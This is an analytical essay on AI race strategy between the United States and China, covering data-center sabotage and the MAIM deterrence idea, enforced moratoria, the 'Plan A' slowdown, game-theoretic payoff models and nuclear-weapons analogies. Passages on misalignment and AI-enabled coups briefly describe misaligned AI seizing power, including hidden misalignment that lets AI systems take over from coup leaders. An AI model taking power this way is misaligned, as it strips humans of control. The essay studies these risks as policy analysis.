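Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country under attack might also move its work underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney replies that most computing power now sits in a few large and fairly vulnerable places, and that protecting it would take money and time, during which the rival might catch up.

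Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also argues that anyone who worries about a secret AI project should worry even more about the open ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview, he estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centers that governments could find. If a secret project could build a superintelligence in two years with what was left, the open projects could probably do it in a few months.

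That is a good argument for monitoring large data centers under an agreement. It is less reassuring if the plan is to destroy them, because that would remove the faster projects and leave the hidden one in front. Sabotage also mostly delays a rival. A country that lost its data centers would still have its researchers and their knowledge, and it would have a new reason to hide whatever it built next.

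Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and harden and disperse their own systems in case the promise fails. He admits that the countries trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. His plan conflicts with MAIM because hardening a data center against attack makes it harder to threaten.

### Acting too early or too late

A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. Mazarr thinks this would undermine MAIM, because the leader would have a reason to hurry. The rival would also have a reason to attack early, while it still could.

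How serious this is depends on how fast AI improves. If it improved very suddenly, the rival might not notice in time. If it improved slowly, the rival could probably keep up and would have little to fear. Delaney thinks the most likely case is in between, with months to years in which the rival could see the danger and respond. MAIM therefore needs AI to improve at a moderate speed, which is possible but hardly guaranteed.

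Deterrence also needs governments that take the danger seriously. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has questioned whether states would have the foresight to consider drastic measures, as have Delaney and his co-author Peter Wildeford. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will know what is at stake. They add that once a country lets AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight, even its allies will have reason to be alarmed, because losing control of those systems would threaten them too.

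Mazarr, writing in 2026, saw little sign of such alarm. He found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and that Chinese experts, by most accounts, saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives MAIM as an example of the hype about what AI will do to deterrence, and a government that regards superintelligence as hype won't risk a war to stop it.

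Frightening governments is also risky, however. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the AI race makes war more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of their RAND study concludes that it does, if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter notes that this leaves people who advise governments with an awkward choice, because officials who understand how much AI could change the world may be more inclined to attack.

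Those officials could also be wrong. In the same volume as Mueller, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make a state highly confident that it could destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion, and it would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centers. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

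### From sabotage to war

Suppose China damaged American data centers and the United States damaged Chinese ones in return. If China had been losing the race, it might be satisfied with the exchange, which Mueller's chapter compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. To deter sabotage, the leading country would therefore have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, a threat that would be more dangerous and less believable.

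Mueller thinks large attacks are easier to deter because their consequences are so obvious. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take more than a few small strikes, and both sides' nuclear arsenals discourage an attack on that scale. Small covert attacks are harder to deter because the attacker may hope to avoid being identified. They also do less damage, so a state that relied on them might feel pressure to escalate.

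Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Under MAD, neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to do so. He is right about this difference, but sabotage wouldn't take away the victim's nuclear weapons, so MAD would still restrain the saboteur. That restraint would also make the threat of sabotage less convincing.

A saboteur also has to offer an assurance. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would gain nothing by giving in. Delaney expects that if China is worried enough to attack, it will also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That seems plausible if China mainly fears loss of control, but less so if it mainly fears American dominance, because China could also remove that danger by winning the race.

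### How likely is it to work?

Delaney gives a rough estimate for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same numbers also imply how often each step would fail:

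| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| **China doesn't expect to lose its power** | 30% |
| **China expects it, but doesn't cause a six-month delay** | 28% |
| **China causes the delay, and the United States doesn't back down** | 17% |
| **China causes the delay, and the United States backs down** | 25% |

Delaney doesn't discuss the 17 percent, but it may matter more than the 25 percent. On his figures, two in five successful Chinese sabotage campaigns would end with the American government refusing to yield. This needn't mean nuclear war, since the United States might simply carry on at better-protected sites. But the steps by which MAIM succeeds are very close to those by which it ends in war.

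The estimate may also underrate MAIM, because Delaney's second step requires actual attacks, while a deterrent works best when nobody has to attack. Delaney presents these figures as his personal estimates.

### Striking to stay ahead

MAIM's supporters mostly imagine a frightened state attacking the leader. In September 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report by Jacob Stokes that raised the opposite possibility. Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese AI data centers, including before China had developed AGI, but that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. The CNAS report isn't official US policy.

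Such strikes would aim to keep China from getting to AGI first, which isn't the same as keeping everyone from rushing. If the Chinese government expected an attack whenever it came close, while American companies carried on, it would have no reason to slow down and a strong reason to hide its work. A threat to attack any project that crossed some line, including American ones, would at least offer China something in return for restraint.

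In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state at war may treat commercial data centers as military targets. But the attacks are poor evidence about MAIM, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Enforcing a moratorium by force

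Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025) quotes his demand that countries in the agreement "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of one. He was asking states to enforce an agreement, not calling for private violence or a nuclear attack.

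In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement that works this out in more detail. It would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large groups of AI chips. If any state, signatory or not, seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could take "protective actions," which might include military ones. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

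These proposals rest on a comparison of two risks. Let $r$ be the chance that the forbidden project would cause human extinction, $e$ the share of that danger that a strike would remove, and $k$ how many times worse than a nuclear war extinction would be. On average, the strike is worth ordering if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below

$$e\,r\,k.$$

Suppose extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war, because some people would survive a war and could rebuild. The highest acceptable risk of war is then:

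| Chance that the project causes extinction | Strike removes half the danger | Strike removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | Any | 45% |
| **10%** | 50% | 5% |
| **1%** | 5% | 0.5% |

Yudkowsky believes that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts him in the top row. His conclusion follows fairly easily from that estimate, and it is hard to call it reckless without disputing the estimate. But even someone who puts the danger at 10 percent would accept a surprisingly high risk of war if one strike would halve that danger.

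The effectiveness of the strike, $e$, deserves as much attention as the probability of extinction but usually gets less. According to Abecassis, Yudkowsky's proposal assumes that other countries can monitor AI progress up to some dangerous level, and that stopping a project at that level would prevent smarter-than-human AI. If the target rebuilt in secret, or if a war destroyed the agreement restraining everyone else, $e$ could be close to zero or even negative.

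A broad agreement would raise $e$ considerably. If nearly every country that makes or buys advanced chips had joined, a violator would struggle to replace what it lost and couldn't use a rival's project as an excuse. A strike would also be less likely to start a nuclear war if the violator were a small state. If the violator were the United States or China, the other members would face the same problems as under MAIM, though with a clearer red line and more allies.

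### Plan A and the power to destroy computing

The AI Futures Project tried to design a less dangerous version of the threat. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants a "verified slowdown" that spreads development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, it puts the chance that anything like it happens at 5 to 20 percent.

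During the slowdown, both countries would keep building data centers, so they could race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore gives each country the power to destroy the other's new computing capacity, which the interview calls "mutually assured compute destruction." The new chips might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Each country might also build its new data centers near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. In a crisis, each country's soldiers could seize the other's data centers without firing missiles at its homeland. Kokotajlo says this could still lead to a world war, but he hopes it would give governments a way to avoid one.

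This arrangement is closer to MAD than MAIM is in one respect. A country that disabled its rival's chips wouldn't protect its own, because the rival could still withhold the codes that the first country's chips need. Neither side would gain by acting first, so a crisis would put less pressure on them to act quickly.

The penalty is much milder than nuclear war, though. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, raised the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that a state that broke the deal might bet that its rival wouldn't wreck its own economy to punish it. Kokotajlo answered that the damage to the punishing state should be high, so that a government would accept it only to prevent something worse and wouldn't use the threat in a quarrel over tariffs.

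However, a country that carries out its threat has more to lose as its economy comes to rely on AI. If losing its AI computing would do the country 10 units of harm and an AI disaster would do 1,000, it should act once the rival's project carries more than a 1 percent risk of disaster (assuming that acting removes the danger). A few years later, when losing its computing would do 100 units of harm, it should wait until the risk reaches 10 percent. Meanwhile, a breakdown would become more dangerous as the stock of chips grows. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this stock to fuel for a fire, and estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

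Davidson would rather stop building data centers and let software improve. If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would need time to build more computing capacity before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but points out that a government can destroy chips but can't undo the invention of an algorithm. He also wants the extra computing power for safety methods that may be inefficient.

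Plan A also depends on a verification system that isn't ready. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists essential parts that nobody has begun to build, while the project's scenario has the whole system working worldwide in about three years. The host countries might also hesitate. Kokotajlo expects some of them to welcome the money and influence, but the Iranian strikes in the Gulf gave them a reason to ask for a lot in return.

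Kokotajlo concedes that the threat could fail. He imagines a new American president who is keen on AI, and companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think disaster is unlikely and don't want to destroy the world economy to prevent it. The United States calls their bluff and goes ahead. He considers even this better than the present course, because everyone would have had several more years to study the problem.

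## Do gambling and coercion replace each other or feed each other?

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the United States gambles on superintelligence while other governments threaten to disable its chips. The two needn't go together, since a government that can already deter attackers may see less need to gamble for a lead, and coercion would then replace gambling. But racing may also provoke threats, and threats may make the other side race harder. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to cause an accident but more useful for threatening people.

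### Does a secure deterrent replace the gamble?

A good deterrent lowers the risk of catastrophe a country should accept to win an AI race, because it makes losing to a rival less harmful. Suppose a country would gain 1 ($G$) by winning, lose 99 ($L$) in a catastrophe, and lose 9 ($D$) if a rival won safely. By the break-even formula $(G+D)/(G+L)$, it should accept up to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If its nuclear weapons would still protect it from the winner, so that $D$ was zero, it should accept only 1 percent.

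Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, $V$ the prize if it does, $D$ the loss if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of attacking. Striking is better than waiting only if

$$V > \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $I = 1$, $D = 9$ and an even chance of success, the prize has to exceed 11. If the chance falls to one in ten, it has to exceed 91. Making retaliation eleven times as bad raises the threshold at even odds from 11 to 101. By contrast, the size of the catastrophe had no effect on Tan's threshold for deploying AGI. A country that can retaliate is fairly safe from attack while it waits, but waiting doesn't make a rival's AGI safer. A nuclear deterrent can therefore replace winning for a country that mainly fears its rival, but it does little if the country's main fear is the technology itself.

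A state whose deterrent is about to fail has a harder choice. Suppose it is sure to lose its independence, a loss of 10, if it does nothing. Racing would halve that risk but add a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 100. The state could also threaten its rival's project. If the rival refused, there would be a 4 percent chance of a war, also a loss of 100, and otherwise the state would be in its original position. The table gives the state's expected losses, with the best choice in bold. All the numbers are invented. In the last column, the state has only a 10 percent chance of losing its independence.

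| | Deterrent failing, threat has a 60% chance of working | Deterrent failing, threat has a 20% chance | Deterrent secure, threat has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 10 | 10 | **1** |
| **Race** | 7.9 | **7.9** | 3.5 |
| **Threaten** | **5.4** | 10.9 | 2.0 |

The secure state does neither. The insecure one threatens if it expects the threat to work and otherwise races, so for this state the two really are substitutes. (It could also do both, and a frightened government probably would.)

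Some responses to a failing deterrent are both a gamble and a threat. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would make their threat of retaliation more believable, but they would be betting that a false alarm would never trigger a launch.

A secure deterrent doesn't necessarily make a state less coercive, either. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional attack if it can win while restricting where, how long and with what forces it fights, and can retaliate if the rival uses nuclear weapons. A secure deterrent provides the ability to retaliate, so the state with the least need to gamble may also be the best placed to make such threats. According to the article, these opportunities are likely to be rare because the restrictions that keep an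 attack from escalating also make it harder to win.

### Force and the risk of nuclear war

In a pure contest of resolve, the balance of military strength hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between power and risk. A challenger decides how much force to use, which determines its chance $p$ of winning a conventional fight. More force also raises the risk $r$ that the fight will turn nuclear, and the defender can influence that risk. Schram (2025), in an appendix on Powell's model, suggests thinking of the defender as changing the alert level of its nuclear forces.

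Suppose the challenger would gain 10 by winning and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that $r = kp^2$, where $k$ measures how dangerous the defender makes the conflict. The challenger's expected payoff is

$$(1-r)\,10p - 1{,}000r.$$

If $k$ is 0.01, the challenger does best with enough force for about a 50 percent chance of winning, at a nuclear risk of about 0.25 percent. If the defender doubles $k$, the challenger cuts its force until it has about a 25 percent chance of winning, and the nuclear risk falls by half. The numbers and the formula for $r$ are illustrative. Powell finds that a sharper trade-off makes large conflicts less likely but small ones more likely.

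In this model, the challenger gambles with the same nuclear risk that the defender uses for brinkmanship. The challenger's use of force creates the danger that the defender exploits, so neither activity replaces the other.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. The longer a war lasts, the more chances there are for a false alarm or a misread order, and wars between evenly matched armies tend to last longest. If $n$ is the rate at which a war turns nuclear by accident and $\alpha$ sets how quickly wars end conventionally, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

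$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{\alpha+n\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $n = 0.04$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance of nuclear war is about 9 percent in an even fight and 3.5 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. A state that is already ahead can therefore make nuclear war less likely by sending more troops.

Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops into Hungary in 1956 and crushed the revolution in about eight days. A long war would have given the West more time to get involved. The explanation is plausible, but Soviet leaders also feared that the revolt would spread through the Eastern Bloc, which was reason enough to end it quickly.

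Schram calls nuclear risk and troops "imperfect substitutes" because nuclear risk frightens both sides. To deter an attack, a defender has to make fighting unattractive to the challenger while remaining willing to fight itself. Suppose the defender values some territory at 18, with the other inputs taken from one of Schram's figures. If the challenger values the territory at 5, the defender needs enough force for a 67 percent chance of winning, and adding nuclear risk lowers that to 50 percent. If the challenger values it at only 2, the same risk raises the requirement from 40 to 50 percent. That challenger is easy to discourage, but the added risk may make it suspect that the defender won't fight at all.

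Schram thinks nuclear risk helped NATO protect West Germany, which both sides valued highly. But in Vietnam, using tactical nuclear weapons might have forced the United States to commit even more troops to remain willing to fight.

These results apply best to limited disputes, such as a skirmish after a data center is sabotaged. Schram's model leaves out stakes so high that a state would deliberately start a nuclear war over them, and a rival's superintelligence might be such a stake. Schram notes, though, that a state about to lose its ability to retaliate might take drastic steps to preserve it.

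### When threats speed up a race

A government can provoke threats without deliberately racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI built by Google's DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If rivals generally think this way, a commercial race between American companies could lead to threats against the United States even if Washington had no part in the race. Patell and Guest warn that fear of American dominance could lead to preventive war, or to reckless AI development by countries trying to keep up.

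Whether a threat speeds up a project or stops it depends partly on how effective the threat is. Suppose a developer can build an AI carefully in three years, with a 5 percent chance of disaster, or rush it in one year, with a 20 percent chance. Success is worth 10, disaster costs 10, and either plan costs 1. If sabotage would end the project without doing any further harm, the expected payoffs are:

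| Chance of sabotage each year | Careful project | Rushed project | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 8.0 | 5.0 | Careful |
| **30%** | 2.1 | 3.2 | Rushed |
| **90%** | −1.0 | −0.4 | Neither |

A moderately effective threat of sabotage makes a developer rush, because a careful project is exposed for longer. Only a very effective threat makes it give up. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could be right that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but a government that tried it with weak tools could speed up development instead. They also warn that if projects became well protected against covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks. Threats would then lead to better defenses, which would lead to more violent threats.

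Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting toward a nuclear weapon before the attack, and that the attack prompted a determined secret program. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. But Syria was in civil war a few years later, so it's hard to tell whether the attack was the reason.

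Threats may also encourage gambling by making rivals more hostile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. A laggard that dreads losing may use a technology before understanding it, and the leader may then act sooner to prevent that. The paper compares this with the incentives for a preventive attack, although here the leader responds to a dangerous gamble by taking one itself.

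### What changes when the technology obeys

An AI that ignores its owner is of little use as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, describe the resulting trade-off. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, while an aligned one would let its owners subjugate everyone else. They think some methods could in principle avoid this trade-off by making AI safer without making it easier to misuse, but they argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the danger of misuse.

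Suppose each side would lose 10 in a disaster. If the technology works, its owner gains 4 and the rival loses 4 by being subjugated. Let $q$ be the technology's reliability, the chance that it works as intended. The owner's expected payoff from deploying it is $4q - 10(1-q)$, and the owner deploys if this is positive.

| Reliability | Owner's expected payoff from deploying | Owner's choice | Rival's expected loss | Part due to subjection |
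|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | −0.2 | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| **80%** | 1.2 | Deploys | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| **95%** | 3.3 | Deploys | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| **100%** | 4.0 | Deploys | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The rival is safest when the technology is too unreliable for the owner to use. Once the owner is willing to deploy it, further improvements help the rival a little, but even a perfect system leaves the rival much worse off than one the owner won't risk using. A rival might therefore be tempted to secretly make the technology less reliable, but this would backfire if the owner didn't notice. If the owner deployed a system that it thought was 80 percent reliable but was really 70 percent reliable, the rival's expected loss would rise to 5.8.

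Reliability also affects blackmail. Suppose the owner demands a concession in return for not deploying the technology. If the technology is 70 percent reliable, the rival has reason to doubt the threat, because the owner would lose 0.2 on average by deploying. At 80 percent, the threat is believable, but the rival can't trust the owner's promise to hold back, since the owner would still gain by deploying after the rival had conceded. A reliable technology is therefore better for imposing one's will than for bargaining, unless the owner can also bind itself not to use it.

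An unreliable technology can still be used for brinkmanship. If it is 70 percent reliable, deployment would make the rival lose 5.8 and the owner only 0.2, so an owner that could commit itself to deploying if the rival refused its demands would have a powerful threat. At 50 percent reliability, the owner would lose 3 by carrying out the threat. Better control reduces the owner's loss, but the owner doesn't need anything close to full control to make the threat.

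### When safety improvements backfire

The owner in this example takes more risk because the technology has become safer. Economists call this *risk compensation*. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* points out that it can happen without competition, though competition often makes it worse.

Stafford and his co-authors model a race between two states. Each state can wait and learn more about a technology, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, and a disaster is worth -1 to both states. A state that fully masters the technology can win without risking a disaster.

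Suppose one state is slightly ahead and losing costs 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it, neither state uses it, and the race has only about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster. If engineers cut the risk per use to 16 percent, both states use the most powerful version immediately and the overall chance rises to about 17 percent. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the overall chance slightly above 6 percent. (These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.)

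Safety improvements are less likely to backfire between very hostile states, which may already be using the most dangerous version. If the penalty for losing is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the states tolerate a higher risk per use before they hold back. Below that level of risk, any improvement makes the race safer.

The evidence from driving is less worrying. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. But in a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless. Drivers have little to gain by taking more risk, though, while a state might gain a decisive advantage. States in an AI race therefore seem more likely than drivers to respond to better safety by taking more risk, but the large effect in the model depends on a small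 safety improvement arriving just when the states are undecided.

### What could a monopolist do?

Ending a race removes the pressure to cut corners, but if it ends because one side has won, the winner may be able to coerce everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup is significantly more likely if a single project develops the most advanced AI. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but a leader with an army of AI systems loyal only to him wouldn't need their cooperation.

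Davidson and colleagues add that a coup in the leading country could give the coup's leaders control of the whole world, because that country might stop others from developing powerful AI or outgrow them. They also think people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI systems. If the misalignment were hidden, the coup might succeed and the AI systems might then seize power from its leaders.

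In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers a permanent, expanding totalitarian state less plausible than a catastrophic war made worse by AI, though these ratings rest on little more than intuition. In one of Martin's scenarios, a government introduces mass surveillance to prevent an AI disaster and never removes it, so a measure adopted against gambling becomes a tool of coercion.

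The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some people wanted to use it, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it wouldn't accept international control of atomic weapons. The US government didn't take his advice, and the monopoly didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, so this history is weak evidence about a technology that might defeat any army.

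### Could a secure leader be safer for everyone?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a leader far enough ahead to pause. Its rivals may see little point in trying to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares a technology race to runners near the finish. Runners who are neck and neck don't want to be caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back to win honestly may cut a corner. The risk of disaster is often lowest when the trailing competitor has almost no chance of winning.

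A leader that is pulling away may have to pass through a period when its rival is desperate but can still win. The rival may also attack during that period. A large lead reduces the danger only if the rival believes it can survive losing.

Restraint could help with this, and it could make the leader more patient too. In the earlier example, suppose the owner gives up the power to subjugate its rival, so that success is worth only 1 to the owner and costs the rival only 1. The owner now waits until the technology is about 91 percent reliable, instead of 71 percent. At 95 percent reliability, the rival's expected loss is 1.45 instead of 4.3. (If most of the owner's gain came from better medicine or faster growth, restraint would protect the rival but wouldn't delay deployment much.)

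The leader has to convince others that it will restrain itself. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard if everyone were certain that the leader was about to gain overwhelming power. Once it had that power, it could gain far more by breaking its promises than it would lose in reputation. A government's intentions can also change when new people take office or when power changes the people already there.

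The leader's task is easier if the rival doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the leader would destroy it. If it were sure the leader would gain the advantage, the leader would have to convince it that the chance of using that advantage to destroy it was at most 10 percent. If it thought the leader had only a 25 percent chance of gaining the advantage, the leader would only have to convince it that the chance of using it that way was at most 40 percent. The Cold War offers some precedent for such restraint, since the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war. The promise also might not have to last forever. A rival that expected to catch up in ten years would need to trust the leader only until then, although that is still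 longer than most American presidents stay in office.

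## Is advanced AI different from nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies?

The Cold War is a useful guide to AI only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant ways. Other technologies may resemble AI more closely in some ways. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret for more than sixty years. The United States took a risk with a civilian technology in April 1955, when regulators under political pressure licensed a new polio vaccine within a day. Some batches made by Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine, and that the resulting outbreak severely paralyzed 164 people and killed 10.

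| | Advanced AI | Nuclear weapons | Soviet biological weapons | 1955 polio vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where disaster can start** | Development or use | Mostly use, but also accidents | Research, testing, production or use | Production, then use |
| **Whether retaliation protects a side that waits** | Not from a rival's accident; perhaps from its domination | Yes, if enough weapons would survive an attack | Hardly, since a secret weapon deters nobody | No enemy to deter |
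| **Winner's prize** | Disputed, from a few months of extra sales to lasting dominance | Large but brief; the US monopoly lasted four years | Unclear even to historians | Sales, shared among several firms |
| **How well people can estimate the risk** | Poorly | Partly, from accidents and false alarms | Partly, but the state hid its accidents | Well, once cases appeared |
| **Visibility** | Data centers are visible; what runs in them isn't | Tests and missile silos are visible; submarines aren't | Hidden, partly in civilian institutes | Public |
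| **Who decides** | Mostly private firms | Governments | A few officials, officers and scientists | Firms, under a government license |
| **Profit before the danger** | A great deal | None from the weapons themselves | None | Little; sales and danger began together |

Cutter's polio vaccine shows how much easier it is to handle a danger when its effects appear quickly. The Swedish researcher Sven Gard had already presented evidence that the method for killing the virus was unreliable, and regulators depended on the manufacturers' own tests. But vaccinated children fell ill within 4 to 15 days, and the paralysis typically began in the arm that had received the injection. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June, and in 1955 it had 88. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by April 27. Delaying vaccination would also have done harm, since polio was already paralyzing children.

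A company can respond to many AI failures by withdrawing the faulty model, but a loss of control that affected everyone might leave nobody able to do so.

### Is it safer to wait in a nuclear standoff?

Tan argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails for AI because a worse catastrophe raises the threshold for moving first only in the nuclear case. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a policy version of the argument, with the conclusion that mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition."

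Tan's two thresholds rest on different assumptions about the rival. In Tan's nuclear standoff, a country that waits gets peace. In his AI race, a country that waits gets its rival's AGI. One formula can cover both. Let $\pi$ be the chance that moving first succeeds, $D$ the loss to both sides if it fails, $I$ the cost of moving, and $b$ the chance that the rival will hold back if this country does. If the winner takes everything and a loser who avoids catastrophe gets zero, moving first is better when the prize $V$ satisfies

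$$V > \frac{I+b(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Setting $b$ to 1 gives Tan's nuclear threshold, and setting it to 0 gives his AI threshold. With $I = 1$ and an even chance of success, the prize has to exceed:

| Chance that the rival holds back | Catastrophe costs 9 | Catastrophe costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** (Tan's nuclear standoff) | 11 | 101 |
| **50%** | 6.5 | 51.5 |
| **10%** | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| **0%** (Tan's AI race) | 2 | 2 |

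So a general who was certain that the enemy was about to launch would also ignore how much damage the war would do. Being disarmed is worse than getting nothing, so the general would be even more eager to strike than the table implies. An AI developer who saw even a 10 percent chance that its rival would hold back would become much more cautious as the potential catastrophe got worse.

Advanced AI still differs from nuclear weapons in why a rival might hold back. If both countries have missiles that would survive an attack, neither can expect a first strike to succeed. Each has a selfish reason to wait, and the other knows it, so neither has to trust the other. An AI developer needs some other reason to be confident in its rival, such as inspections or a shared fear of the technology.

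Tan also assumes that the loser can't retaliate. But a country losing an AGI race might still have its nuclear missiles, at least for a while. Suppose an AGI has an 80 percent chance of working and costs 1 unit to deploy, and the leader expects a 10 percent chance of an attack that would do 100 units of damage. If the follower would attack only when it had nothing more to lose by attacking, the benefit a working AGI must bring to justify deploying it rises from 1.25 to 13.75 units. The risk of retaliation could therefore restrain an AI race too.

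But the follower would be threatening to start a nuclear war over a computer program, and that threat is hard to believe unless the follower expects to lose nearly everything otherwise. The threat would also stop working once the AGI could disable the missiles. If Fearon is right that even AGI is unlikely to make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power safe, that may take a long time, and Tan overstates the contrast.

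### The price of being ready to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence was also a gamble. To be able to retaliate, a country needs weapons it can launch quickly, but weapons that are ready to launch are more prone to accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan discusses this problem in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, using Peter Feaver's term "always/never dilemma" for the demand that nuclear weapons always work when leaders order their use and never go off otherwise.

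In the 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command wanted to keep some bombers armed and ready at all times. The National Security Archive describes a 1959 study in which Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, called safety under this policy "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages." Later, in Operation Chrome Dome, B-52s flew around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 nuclear weapons accidents involving Air Force aircraft between February 1950 and January 1968. In 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs exploded, scattering plutonium over the countryside.

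None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but 25 accidents are too few to show that the risk was very low. If each had carried an independent 11 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no explosion in all 25. Engineers had good reasons to think the true figure was far lower, including the design of the bombs and the lack of a nuclear core aboard some of the early ones. Even so, a weapons laboratory wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known," according to a 2001 history that the National Security Archive obtained. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, edited by Scouras (2021), Bennett notes thirteen close calls involving accidental or unauthorized detonation.

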